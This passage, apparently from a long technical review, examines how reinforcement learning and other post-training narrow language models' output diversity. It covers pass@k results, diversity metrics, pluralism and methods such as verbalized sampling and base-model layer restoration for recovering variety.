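Yang found that, of the problems the starting model solved once in 128 attempts, the model trained with ProRL never solved 44%, but its median success rate on the rest was seven times the starting model's. Results also diverged on two AIME problems that the starting model had solved 14 times each in 128 attempts. The model trained with ProRL solved one 105 times and never solved the other.

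On the problems that DeepScaleR and ProRL lost, a single wrong answer made up more than half of the responses. In about half of these cases, that answer was already the starting model's most common wrong answer. On nine such problems, ProRL hardly improved when given the first 2,048 tokens of a correct solution, and with 4,096 tokens it reached a correct answer only 17% of the time. In these cases, training seems to have concentrated probability on a wrong answer.

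Yang also reports that the crossovers disappear when the lost problems are removed. At k = 128 this is true by definition, because removing the losses leaves only the trained model's gains. The repeated wrong answers and the failed attempts to steer ProRL are better evidence about the cause.

In a controlled experiment, Yang trained copies of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with either RLVR or SFT and tested them on 3,000 new problems. All four RLVR versions fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts per problem and solved 10 to 17 fewer problems at 4,096 attempts, although only one of these crossovers passed the full test. The SFT version stayed ahead of the base model throughout and solved 24 more problems at 4,096 attempts. In a separate test with 256 attempts per problem, the base model gave an average of 18.2 different final answers, the SFT version 8.6 and the RLVR versions about 4. Many of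 the lost answers were wrong, so the SFT version could give less varied answers than the base model and still solve more problems.

### Longer or more exploratory training

One response to Yue and colleagues is that their models had not trained for long enough. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes the argument that reinforcement learning can discover solutions beyond the original model's reach if it is given novel tasks and enough time. ProRL was an attempt to do this by training for longer on a wider range of subjects. Its results in the table give mixed support. The trained model solved 11 problems that its starting model had missed, but failed on three times as many that the starting model had solved. Such training may help more in subjects other than competition mathematics.

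More passes over the same problems can do harm. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. By the end, the model got at least seven of eight attempts right on 64% of the training problems. Further updates on these problems could still narrow the model's output while hardly raising pass@256.

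During the same training, some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but more became unsolvable. A falling pass@256 therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing new.

Chen and colleagues next updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and its pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. They penalised wrong answers, and lowering the probability of common mistakes leaves more probability for other answers. The model could therefore improve even if, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, such problems offer no successful reasoning to reinforce.

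The full method gives most weight to unsolved problems and a little to those solved once in eight attempts. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, it raised pass@1 from 28.5% to 37.1% and left pass@256 at the base model's 78.5%, whereas a standard method reduced pass@256 to 68.7%. GRPO reached a pass@1 of 39.6%, so preserving pass@256 meant accepting a slightly lower pass@1.

Liu (2026) proves in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* that some loss is unavoidable under certain assumptions. Suppose a model chooses between two strategies, one that solves every algebra problem and one that solves every geometry problem, and neither solves the other kind. The test is 70% algebra and 30% geometry. If training raises the use of the algebra strategy from 60% to 90%, pass@1 rises from 54% to 66%. But the success rate per attempt on geometry falls from 40% to 10%, and pass@16 over the whole test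 falls from almost 100% to 94%.

The proof assumes that each strategy has a fixed success rate and solves some problems that no other strategy can. If one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, a model can switch to it without doing worse on any problem. Training might also raise a strategy's success rate. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that this is how new abilities emerge, because errors compound over a long solution. A model that gets each step of a 50-step solution right 80% of the time will succeed about once in 70,000 attempts. At 95% per step, it will succeed about once in 13. Training would then make an almost unsolvable problem solvable by improving skills the model already had. Liu's conclusion that reinforcement learning cannot extend what a model can solve depends on assuming that this doesn't happen.

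### Several correct answers to one problem

*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) measures whether a model has stopped using some correct solutions, which pass@k does not show. It uses ModeBench, a benchmark whose checker identifies which solution the model used as well as whether it is correct. Two of the five tasks distinguish methods. For example, a model that must make 18 from 3, 6 and 9 can write 3 + 6 + 9 or 9 × 6 ÷ 3, which count as different solutions, but swapping two added numbers does not create a new one. The other three tasks distinguish valid answers, such as different colourings of a graph or different sets of ingredients for a snack. The checker does not need a judging model or embeddings, but the measure covers only tasks where a program can define what makes two solutions different.

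The main score is the chance that two correct answers to the same problem differ, which is one minus their collision probability. For Qwen2.5-3B, the score fell after training in 14 of 15 comparisons, one for each pairing of three RLVR methods with the five tasks. On the Python task, the model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 afterward, depending on the method. The score is averaged only over problems with at least two correct answers, so training may have changed which problems are counted as well as how varied the answers are.

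These results contrast with those for the Olmo 3 models that kept 93% of the base model's variety under direct reinforcement learning. That figure came from embeddings of all answers, right or wrong, on a wide range of tasks, so it could easily fail to reflect narrowing among correct solutions.

Leading commercial models were also very repetitive. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 graph-colouring problems eight times each and was right every time, but gave an average of only 1.16 different colourings per problem. Even 512 attempts left many valid colourings unfound. Measuring how much of this repetition came from RLVR would require earlier versions of the model. The prompts asked for one answer, so repeating it was not a mistake.

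d'Aliberti and colleagues reduced the narrowing by saving one example of each correct solution that the model found during training. The model then practised all the saved solutions to a problem equally, however rarely it had found them. This interrupts the feedback that Sinha and colleagues described, in which common answers receive more reinforcement because they appear more often. Added to an existing method called MaxRL, it increased the chance that two correct answers differ by 0.30 for a model with 0.5 billion parameters and by 0.09 for one with 3 billion. Pass@8 rose by 31 and 15 points respectively. Practising solutions in proportion to how often the model had found them preserved less variety. A KL penalty could also preserve variety, usually at a greater cost in accuracy, although it did better than replay on two tasks where the original model was already varied.

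### Matching the rewards within a group

*Beyond Mode Collapse* introduces Distribution-Matching Policy Optimization (DMPO). For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and DMPO assigns each answer a target share proportional to e^(reward/α), where α controls how strongly the target favours high rewards. DMPO compares these shares with the model's relative preferences among the answers, computed from each answer's average log-probability per token, and adds the squared differences to the GRPO loss.

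If two of four answers earn a reward of 1, the other two earn 0 and α is 1, each correct answer has a target share of 37% and each wrong one 13%. DMPO pushes equally good answers towards equal shares, which ordinary reward maximisation does not do. It cannot help a correct answer that is missing from the group. By itself it would also preserve some wrong answers, but the GRPO part of the loss counteracts this.

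The main tests were optimisation problems, such as finding a short route through several cities. The score compares each solution with one from a conventional algorithm, and invalid solutions get zero. DMPO scored 43.9% on problems in text, compared with 40.1% for GRPO, and 43.1% on problems in images, compared with 38.4%. On six mathematics benchmarks, DMPO's average accuracy was 44.5% and GRPO's was 42.5%.

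The paper presents these gains in quality as evidence that the model explored more, but it does not count distinct solutions, and DMPO's entropy was lower than GRPO's during training. The optimisation tasks also gave higher rewards to better solutions, so they do not test whether training narrows the model's output to a few of many equally rewarded answers.

### A base model that proved nothing

Sometimes a base model produces no correct answers, so reinforcement learning has none to remove. Burton (2026), in *Inference-Time Diversity in RL-Trained Lean Theorem Provers*, tested DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 on 244 theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The base version proved none of them with 64 attempts per theorem. It often wrote a placeholder instead of a proof or repeated the theorem. The version trained with reinforcement learning proved 38 theorems with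 16 attempts per theorem, 42 with 32, and still 42 with 64.

Burton then started the attempts with different tactics, which are commands that carry out steps of a proof. The trained model proved 55 theorems with 16 attempts at each and 60 with 64, compared with 38 for ordinary sampling with 16 attempts. Rewording the instructions instead also gave 38, and adding irrelevant comments gave 25. The model could evidently find more proofs than it usually did, but the size of the gain is less certain. With 16 attempts, the gain was 17 theorems in the main run but averaged about 12 over three runs.

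Burton concludes that reinforcement learning created the ability to prove theorems and also caused the collapse. The comparison with the base model cannot establish that it caused the collapse, because the base model produced no valid proofs whose variety could be measured. DeepSeek also applied supervised fine-tuning between the two versions, so it is uncertain whether reinforcement learning created the ability. The comparison between different openings is more useful here because it shows that the trained model's usual output is narrow relative to what the same model can produce.

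### One attempt or many

Narrowing helps someone who will read only one answer if it makes that answer more likely to be right. ProRL solved 72% of the competition problems on the first attempt, and its starting model solved 60%. The starting model overtook ProRL only at about 25 attempts per problem, and at 128 it led by two percentage points. Most chatbot users would be better off with ProRL.

Varied output is more useful when a program can check many attempts with little compute. In theorem proving, one success in 256 attempts is enough, because Lean will identify the valid proof. Thorough software tests can do the same for code. For an ordinary mathematics question, however, pass@256 overstates what a user can get from a varied model, because the benchmark's grader has the correct answer and the user does not. The user could take a majority vote, but that fails when most attempts share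 the same mistake.

Narrowing to fewer correct answers does no harm if any correct answer will do, but it becomes a problem when circumstances rule out the usual one. d'Aliberti and colleagues collected eight answers from each model and then ruled out an option, such as an ingredient or a colour. Models that had trained on their saved solutions were more likely to have a valid answer left among the eight.

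## How much of the lost variety was useful

Tuning removes some useless variety, as when a base model asked about a president drifts into internet gambling law. Some researchers argue that most of the lost variety consisted of errors, digressions or fragments of a fuller answer, so a model's diversity score may fall while its answers improve. Testing this requires separating good answers from bad ones before measuring variety. The result depends on the task and on how strict the standard for a good answer is.

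### Several answers in one

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with its chat version on questions that have more than one defensible answer. It used a set of 434 short questions on controversial subjects and a set of 50 open-ended requests for information, suggestions or advice. Each model answered every question five times.

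By a simple measure of word overlap, tuning greatly reduced variety. The measure divides the number of word stems that two answers share by the number that appear in either one. Average overlap rose from 0.17 to 0.36 on the controversial questions and from 0.11 to 0.34 on the open-ended requests. But the chat model's answers to the controversial questions were also about eleven times as long as the base model's, and GPT-4 rated their helpfulness at 4.8 out of 5, up from 2.2.

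Lake and colleagues tested whether the chat model had dropped anything useful by having GPT-4 rate how helpful each base answer was and how fully a chat answer covered its information. On the open-ended requests, base answers with information missing from the chat answer tended to be unhelpful, while the helpful ones mostly repeated what the chat answer contained. A single chat answer often combined points that were spread across several base answers.

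The models' positions changed in a similar way. On the controversial questions, the base model mostly answered yes or no, whereas the chat model presented both sides much more often and was more consistent across attempts. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) names the two kinds of variety involved. A model has distributional pluralism if it gives each answer in the same proportion as a target population does. It has Overton pluralism if it presents the whole range of reasonable answers, which it can do in a single response.

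Suppose a question has five reasonable answers. One model gives one of them at random each time, and another lists all five every time. The first has a collision probability of 0.2 and the second has a collision probability of 1, so by that measure the second has collapsed completely. But someone who asks once learns five answers from the second model and only one from the first. Asking the first model five times would give them an average of only 3.4 different answers.

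There are two reasons for caution about the Llama 2 results. First, long answers on one subject tend to share more words than short ones, so length may explain some of the rise in overlap. It can't explain all such differences, because GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to the controversial questions were a quarter as long as the chat model's and overlapped even more. Second, GPT-4 rated the helpfulness of the base model's whole answers, not of the missing information, so a curt answer with one good, neglected argument could score badly.

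Presenting both sides is not always an improvement either, for example when the question is whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, which is one of the controversial questions. Similarly, text-davinci-002 kept replying that there is no one answer to whether bugs are real, which did little to widen the range of views it gave users.

Lake and colleagues also tested whether the base model could already produce the chat model's answers. They gave the base model three of the chat model's answers with summaries, plus a summary of the answer they wanted. On the open-ended requests, the closest of its five attempts overlapped with a chat answer by 0.33, almost the same as the average overlap between two chat answers. The test favoured the base model, because the summary gave away much of the content and only the best of five attempts counted. The result still fits the idea that tuning concentrates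 a model on one useful part of what it could already write.

Lake and colleagues tested no open model larger than 7 billion parameters and did not study questions about identity. They warn against taking their results as evidence that tuned models handle diverse viewpoints well in high-stakes settings.

### Programs that run

In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025), Shypula, Li and colleagues ran programs to avoid the problem of judging meaning. They wrote 108 open-ended programming tasks that described the input but let the model decide what to compute. Models wrote 32 programs for each task, and the researchers ran every program on the same test inputs. A program was valid if it returned an output each time without an error. Two valid programs had the same meaning if all their outputs matched.

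Their main score, effective semantic diversity, is the number of different behaviours among the valid programs, divided by 32. Suppose one model writes 16 valid programs with 12 different behaviours, and another writes 28 valid programs with 16 different behaviours. The first model scores 38% and the second 50%, although the first has a higher proportion of distinct programs among its valid ones (75%, compared with 57%).

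Shypula and colleagues compared Llama models at different stages of tuning. The table shows how preference training changed each measure relative to SFT, in standard deviations. A positive number means the preference-trained models scored higher.

| Measure | Reinforcement learning | All preference training, including DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Share of programs that are valid | +3.19 | +0.97 |
| Variety in wording | −1.20 | −0.83 |
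| Variety in syntax | −2.43 | −1.30 |
| Embedding distance | −2.29 | −1.86 |
| Effective semantic diversity | +2.49 | +0.77 |
| Variety in meaning among valid programs only | −3.12 | −1.31 |

The models trained with reinforcement learning wrote programs that looked more alike, but their valid programs did a wider range of things. Among valid programs alone, the ranking reverses, and the SFT models have fewer duplicates (last row). Preference training made each valid program more likely to duplicate another, but it produced so many more valid programs that the total number of distinct behaviours rose. DPO alone had a smaller effect on that total, which could be due to chance.

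The two rankings suit different purposes. Someone who will look at 32 programs gets more usable ideas from the model trained with reinforcement learning. Someone who can easily discard failures and keep sampling until they have a thousand working programs may find fewer duplicates with the SFT model. The reinforcement learning comparison covers only three models from the Tülu 3 family, each with three prompts, though reinforcement learning came out ahead in all nine pairings. Validity is also a low standard, because a program that returns something pointless still passes.

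### Stories that read well

The same researchers tested 100 creative writing prompts, using GPT-4.1 mini to judge the stories' quality and similarity. They scored each pair of stories by multiplying the two quality scores together and then by the pair's dissimilarity. The table gives averages over three prompt formats for models built on Llama 3.1, calculated from the published scores. All scores run from 0 to 100.

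| Model | Quality | Variety, ignoring quality | Variety, weighted by quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, base | 33 | 72 | 9 |
| 8B, SFT | 57 | 59 | 19 |
| 8B, DPO | 88 | 32 | 19 |
| 8B, reinforcement learning (PPO) | 89 | 28 | 19 |
| 70B, base | 50 | 66 | 15 |
| 70B, SFT | 62 | 55 | 19 |
| 70B, DPO | 90 | 27 | 19 |
| 70B, reinforcement learning (PPO) | 91 | 26 | 18 |

The base models have the most varied output, but they score lowest when variety is weighted by quality. Training after SFT hardly changes the weighted score, because the gain in quality and the loss of variety cancel out. Shypula and colleagues report a large increase in the weighted score from SFT to reinforcement learning, but their published scores do not show one. The models trained with reinforcement learning scored higher than the SFT models in only four of nine comparisons, and slightly lower on average. Meta's own tuned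 versions of Llama 3.1 scored below their base models at both sizes.

The result also depends on the formula. Because quality counts twice, an increase from 57 to 89 multiplies the score by about 2.4, enough to offset a loss of more than half the variety. If quality counted only once, the SFT version of the 8B model would score about 34 and the PPO version about 25. No formula can settle how much better a story must be to make up for being more like the last one, because that depends on whether the reader wants one story or many.

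### Variety among correct answers

Where a program can check answers, researchers can filter out errors without deciding how much weight to give quality. Karouzos and colleagues did this for six tasks in their study of the Olmo 3 training stages. They measured embedding distance among all 16 answers to a prompt, then among the correct answers only. If variety falls as much among correct answers as overall, a drop in the model's errors cannot explain the loss.

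How much of the base model's variety came from wrong answers differed greatly between tasks. On IFEval, a set of requests with checkable rules such as a word limit, the model's embedding distance was 0.35 for all answers and 0.33 for the correct ones, so errors added little variety. On HumanEval, a set of Python functions to write, the figures were 0.41 and 0.12, so most of the variety came from programs that did not work.

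The table shows how much of the overall drop in variety remained among correct answers. The first column of figures gives the shares Karouzos and colleagues report. The other two are calculated from the average scores they publish for the base model and the finished Think and Instruct models.

| Task | Reported | From averages: Think | From averages: Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 83% | 95% | 91% |
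| Mathematics (three sets) | 57–64% | 70–71% | 60–70% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 38% | 65% | 62% |
| HumanEval | under 10% | – | 10% |

The order of the tasks is broadly the same either way, but the figures for MBPP differ widely, and Karouzos and colleagues do not explain how they calculated theirs. The narrowing on MBPP seems substantial when measured by program structure. A score that compares the syntax trees of correct programs fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.59 in the finished Think model and 0.69 in the Instruct model.

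The HumanEval figure is less reliable than it looks. Variety among correct answers can be measured only on problems that a model solved at least twice. With 16 attempts per problem, the base model solved 14% of HumanEval, compared with 96% for the Think model, so the two scores cover very different sets of problems. The few problems the base model solved were probably easy ones, which have less room for variety.

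For requests like those in IFEval, most of the lost variety came from answers that followed the rules. Some of those answers may have been poor in other ways, because the checker tests only the rules. In mathematics, more than half of the loss was among correct solutions, but the base model's correct solutions varied little to begin with. For a grade-school problem, they were about as varied as 1.7 completely different solutions, compared with 1.3 to 1.6 for the finished models. Stories and contested questions have no correct answer to filter by, so this method cannot show how much of the loss mattered.

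### When wrong answers help

Variety can be useful even among errors. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over six wrong answers, each wrong answer gets 10%, and choosing the most common answer over many attempts will give the right one. If all its mistakes are the same, that wrong answer gets 60% and is chosen instead.

On grade-school mathematics, voting over 16 attempts raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but the Think model's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. The Think model had little room to improve, so comparing two models with similar accuracy is more informative. On algebra problems, one of the RL-Zero models and the Think model without its reasoning both solved about 49% on the first attempt. Voting added 15 percentage points for the RL-Zero model and 7 for the Think model. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to more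 varied correct solutions. But a vote counts only final answers, and all correct solutions to a given problem have the same one, so how much the wrong answers differ from one another should matter more.

On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, errors tend to agree, and voting lowered the accuracy of every model.

The benefit of scattered errors also has limits. On grade-school mathematics, a vote among 16 base-model answers still did worse than a single answer from the Think model.

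### What different tasks need

*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should decide what kind of variety a task needs before measuring that variety. It distinguishes eight types of task.

| Type of task | Example | Useful variety |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | None |
| Several correct answers | Any Spanish-speaking country | Different correct answers |
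| Random choice | Rolling an imaginary die | Different outcomes |
| Problem with a checkable solution | The number of divisors of 196 | Different methods, same answer |
| Practical or design problem | A comfortable room that uses little energy | Different solutions |
| Factual enquiry | Why Isaac Newton is famous | Different factual perspectives |
| Creative writing | A riddle | Different creative elements, such as plot or genre |
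| Advice or opinion | A good Mother's Day gift | Different views |

In a test of these distinctions, 22 people judged 105 pairs of answers. Half the group judged whether a user would find the answers meaningfully different, and the other half applied the definition for that type of task. The two groups' majority verdicts correlated at 0.90. The judgments of language models using the task-specific definitions correlated at 0.90 to 0.94 with those of the people who had not been given the definitions. The correlation was 0.78 for embedding distance and 0.60 for the NoveltyBench classifier.

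The models' advantage may be smaller in practice. Two of the three methods used to generate the pairs involved asking for the kind of difference that the definitions describe. Each type of task also had only 15 pairs, and the study left out mathematics because the participants lacked the training to judge it.

Dhingra sorts tasks by purpose instead. Besides factual and creative work, the purposes include safety, which usually calls for consistency, and the fair representation of social groups, which calls for variety. One request can involve several purposes. Someone who asks how to manage severe chronic pain should get the same facts and warnings about dangerous doses every time, but also a range of treatments. A single diversity score for the whole answer would combine variation the user wants with variation that could do harm.

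Neither scheme specifies whether the variety should appear within one answer or across many. A question about the largest Spanish-speaking country needs only one answer. For advice on a contested question, a single reply that sets out the main views will usually serve a reader better than one view chosen at random. A simulated opinion survey needs many answers, in the same proportions as the population's. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that anyone who claims to represent people's judgements should specify whose, such as a country's or a particular subgroup's.

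### Why a list cannot replace independent samples

One tuned answer can contain the content of several base answers, which helps a person who asks once and reads the whole reply. But a researcher who simulates 1,000 survey respondents needs independent samples, and 1,000 balanced summaries don't show how many people hold each view.

Lists can also make users' choices more alike. If 1,000 people ask for Mother's Day gift ideas, receive the same five suggestions and take the first, they will all buy the same thing, even though each reply was varied. Independent samples would have made their choices more varied.

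For some tasks, a user can turn a list of answers into samples by having a program pick items at random, provided the list is complete and the user knows how often each item should come up. This works well for gifts and much less well for fiction, because the list would contain plot summaries rather than full stories. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) therefore compares model outputs with individual human responses, which can reveal events and relationships that people write about and models leave out. Checking only whether a list of opinions is complete would miss these.

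Using the base model does not solve the problem either. Its samples are independent, but many are unusable, and the mix of answers depends on its training text and the prompt, so it may not match the population a researcher wants to study. Lake and colleagues note that their comparison cannot detect views missing from the base model. Someone who needs a faithful sample has to check the model, tuned or not, against people's actual answers.

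## Experiments that restore variety

If a new prompt or sampling method makes a tuned model's answers more varied, the model's weights must still have held the alternatives. If variety returns only when researchers restore pretrained weights or train the model differently, tuning may have erased some alternatives or only made them hard to elicit. These experiments therefore test explanations of mode collapse as well as remedies for it. Some of the added variety can be errors and digressions, so researchers also need to check quality whenever variety increases.

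### Asking for several answers at once

When Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for a joke about coffee, all three gave the same one. In *Verbalized Sampling*, they propose asking the model for a distribution of answers instead of a single one. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, and the model gives them all in one reply. The user can keep all five or pick one at random, with or without using the stated probabilities. A user who needs more jokes can repeat the request rather than ask for a very long list, which lowers the quality.

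This might work because even a fully collapsed model, which always gives its most likely reply, can give varied answers within a single list. Such a model tells the same joke whenever a user asks for one about coffee. If the user asks for five, its most likely reply is probably a list of different jokes, because lists in the training text rarely repeat the same one. The researchers argue that asking for probabilities helps further, because the most likely reply should then resemble the distribution the model learned in pretraining.

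Tests of the method covered models including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 30 answers collected for each of 100 prompts for poems, stories and jokes. The table gives average embedding distance, from 0 to 100, and people's ratings of how different pairs of answers were, from 1 to 4.

| | Separate requests | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems, embedding distance | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
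| Stories, embedding distance | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes, embedding distance | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |
| Poems, human rating | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories, human rating | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes, human rating | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Verbalized sampling multiplied embedding distance by 1.6 to 2.1, but a plain list accounted for 59% to 89% of that gain. The probabilities mattered more in the human ratings. People saw almost no difference in variety between stories from a plain list and stories from separate requests, but rated the stories with probabilities as more varied.

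*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports results less favourable to verbalized sampling. It measured what share of the valid answers to simple questions a model gave when allowed up to 100 answers. GPT-4o covered 92.8% when the user's message plainly asked for all the answers, and 77.6% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. Much of that difference came from putting the instruction in the system prompt, where a plain request covered only 76.3%. Asking GPT-4o for probabilities raised coverage slightly when the request was in the system prompt and lowered it when the request was in the user's message. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, asking for probabilities raised coverage in both places.

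Pooling answers from several lists can also exaggerate variety. Suppose a model writes the same five unrelated jokes in each of six lists. The 30 jokes form 435 pairs, and 360 of those pairs contain two different jokes, so the average distance between jokes is high even though the model wrote only five distinct ones.

Two other experiments in *Verbalized Sampling* are less open to this objection. In one, GPT-4.1 wrote 1,000 competition mathematics questions, and the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on them. Qwen's average accuracy on three benchmarks was 27.2% before fine-tuning, 26.1% after training on questions requested separately, 30.5% on questions requested in plain lists and 32.7% on questions produced with verbalized sampling. In the other, models played people deciding whether to donate to charity, and each conversation continued with one reply drawn from several candidates. The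 simulated donations matched real people's more closely than under ordinary prompting.

Verbalized sampling increased variety 1.5 to 2 times as much in larger models as in smaller ones, and the larger models lost less quality. Their quality improved when they were instructed to think first. Overall, the researchers report that the method recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity.

### Removing the chat template

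A tuned model normally receives each request inside a chat template, a fixed layout with special tokens that mark who is speaking. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five tuned models the same requests with and without the template. Answers were more varied without it in 41 of 45 comparisons across nine tasks. On one set of short stories, removing the template doubled the average embedding distance for Llama 3 8B from 0.19 to 0.38.

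Replacing the special tokens with meaningless ones, or with the plain words "user" and "assistant", recovered only part of this variety. Telling the model to be creative often increased variety less than removing the template did. In one model's answers to fiction prompts, the instruction raised embedding distance only from 0.33 to 0.34, compared with 0.48 without the template. The instruction also made book recommendations less varied.

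Peeperkorn and colleagues also gave tuned models the same human-written story openings with and without a chat template, and found that the stories were less varied with the template. These results fit janus's observation that text-davinci-002 gave more varied random numbers when the prompt imitated a Python session. Some of the repetition that tuning causes seems to depend on the prompt's format, so a tuned model can still produce varied text in an unfamiliar format.

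The answers also tend to get worse. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B with a template, then removed the template at inference. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 39% to 24%, and the score on IFEval's checkable instructions fell from 31% to 16%, although the model wrote correct Python functions more often. Some of the added variety probably came from worse answers.

Yun and colleagues trained and tested a second version of the model without the template, which avoided this mismatch. This version gave more varied answers than the templated one on eight of the nine tasks and solved 44% of the mathematics problems. The result comes from one small model, but it suggests that the template itself can reduce variety, even when a model receives requests in the format it learned.

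### When context no longer changes the answer

A user who knows which view they want can ask for it, if the model can still express it. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested this in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* with questions about everyday decisions that have two reasonable answers, such as an individualist one and a collectivist one. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side. They counted a question as steerable only if the model chose each side's answer when instructed to.

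With SFT, the models soon chose the trained side by default on nearly all new questions. As training continued, they also became worse at taking the other side when instructed, even on topics absent from the training data. By the end of SFT, Llama's steerability was close to zero. DPO and RLHF had similar effects, which were stronger when the penalty for diverging from the original model was weaker. Models stayed steerable for longer when they answered in their own words, and some that no longer chose the opposing option could still argue for it.

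Refusal explained few of the failures. In most cases, the model also could not identify which answer matched the requested view. Dierking and colleagues then briefly trained the final Llama models to match answers with views. Steerability on new questions rose from near zero to over 90%, and the models mostly kept their trained defaults. The fast recovery suggests that one-sided training had suppressed the distinction between the views without erasing it. However, the matching and steering prompts had similar wording, so some of the gain may be transfer between two nearly identical tasks.

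The training was deliberately one-sided and does not represent how developers tune commercial models. But the experiment shows that prompting can fail to bring back the alternative even when a little further training restores it.

Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to keep several views in a model's default answers. Their method, stance-distribution matching, adds a second penalty to reinforcement learning, which grows as the model's mix of views moves away from a chosen target, q. If λ is the strength of this penalty and β that of the usual KL penalty, the optimum gives each view s a share proportional to

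(share under ordinary RLHF)^(1−α) × q(s)^α, where α = λ/(λ + β)

Suppose ordinary RLHF would give one of two views 98% of the time and the target is an even split. Setting λ equal to β lowers that view's share to 88%, and setting λ to nine times β lowers it to 60%. The relative probabilities of answers that express the same view stay as they would be under ordinary RLHF.

In two preliminary tests, the method moved a Llama 3 model towards the target on one cultural dimension while a reward pushed it to one side of a second dimension. The practical version measures the mix of answers across many prompts combined, so a model could meet the target and still take the same side every time it is asked a particular question.

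### Why temperature often helps little

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, give the branching factor an exact definition:

B = exp(H/N)

where H is the entropy of the whole answer and N is its length in tokens. A branching factor of 1.2 over 20 tokens corresponds to about 38 equally likely continuations. A factor of 2.4 corresponds to about 40 million.

In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, the base model's branching factor was usually two to five times that of its tuned version. At the start of an answer, it could be ten times as high, for example 12 compared with 1.2. In one public series of models, the branching factor fell from 4.05 to 2.35 after SFT, and to 2.17 after either DPO or reinforcement learning.

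Raising the temperature adds little useful variety when one token dominates, as text-davinci-002's answers showed. Nucleus sampling, a common method that keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold, can remove every alternative. With a threshold of 0.9, a token with probability 0.97 is the only one kept.

When Yang and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1 and turned off nucleus sampling, accuracy on science and engineering questions fell from 78.0% to 63.5% for the base version of Llama 3 70B, but only from 78.5% to 75.9% for the tuned version. Tuned models are not always this insensitive to sampling settings, since accuracy fell from 63.0% to 50.5% for the tuned Llama 3.1 8B. Yun and colleagues found that higher temperatures increased variety, but by less when the prompt used a chat template.

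Some of the narrowing within an answer happens without tuning. Both base and tuned models usually show a falling branching factor as they write, because each new token depends on the text so far. When Yang and colleagues replaced a model's earlier text with random tokens, the factor jumped and then fell again.

Researchers tested whether tuning creates predictable text or only leads a model to it. They suspected that openings such as "Sure" steer a model towards predictable continuations that the base model already contains. They had the base version of Llama 3 70B write answers, and let the much smaller Llama 3 8B Instruct supply a word whenever the base model was unsure of its next token. Most of these words came early in the answer, and the base model's branching factor then dropped.

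A few words can therefore narrow a base model's output without any change to its weights. Style may not be the only cause, because the tuned model supplied words where the base model was undecided, and some of those words may have determined the content of the answer. Inserting words from a small base model instead would be a useful comparison.

If early words determine much of an answer, attempts to add variety should also come early. Burton's experiment with different opening tactics for proofs is consistent with this, as is a test in which Yang and colleagues restarted a reasoning model's answers partway through. Restarting at the 25th token lowered accuracy, and restarting at the 200th lowered it more.

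### Bringing back the base model

Conformative decoding uses the base model's probabilities to help choose each token. In the version that Peeperkorn and colleagues tested, nucleus sampling first selects tokens that together have at least 95% of the tuned model's probability. The method then averages the tuned and base models' log-probabilities for each of these tokens and samples from the result.

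Suppose the tuned model gives two words probabilities of 0.90 and 0.09, while the base model gives them 0.3 and 0.2. The second word's chance rises from 9% to about 21%. If the tuned model had given the first word 0.96, the selection would have excluded the second word, and the base model could not have restored it.

This restriction protects quality but limits the gains in variety. Stories became modestly more varied for most of the models tested, a statistically significant change, and a measure of how closely they resembled human stories held steady. The main exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which showed no significant gain in variety within a prompt and became less varied in wording. It had also lost the least variety during tuning. The method requires more computation because it runs two models at once.

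*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (Zhang, Wang and Soh, 2026) describes selective layer restoration, a method that permanently replaces one block of a tuned model's layers with the same layers from its base model. Layers are the successive stages through which a language model processes text. The hybrid is the same size as the tuned model and needs no further training.

To choose the block, the researchers asked the model for random digits or letters, such as an integer from 0 to 5. They measured quality as the total probability of valid answers, and variety as the entropy among those answers. They tried every block of consecutive layers and kept the one that gave the most variety while retaining at least 90% of the tuned model's quality. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best block was layers 12 to 17.

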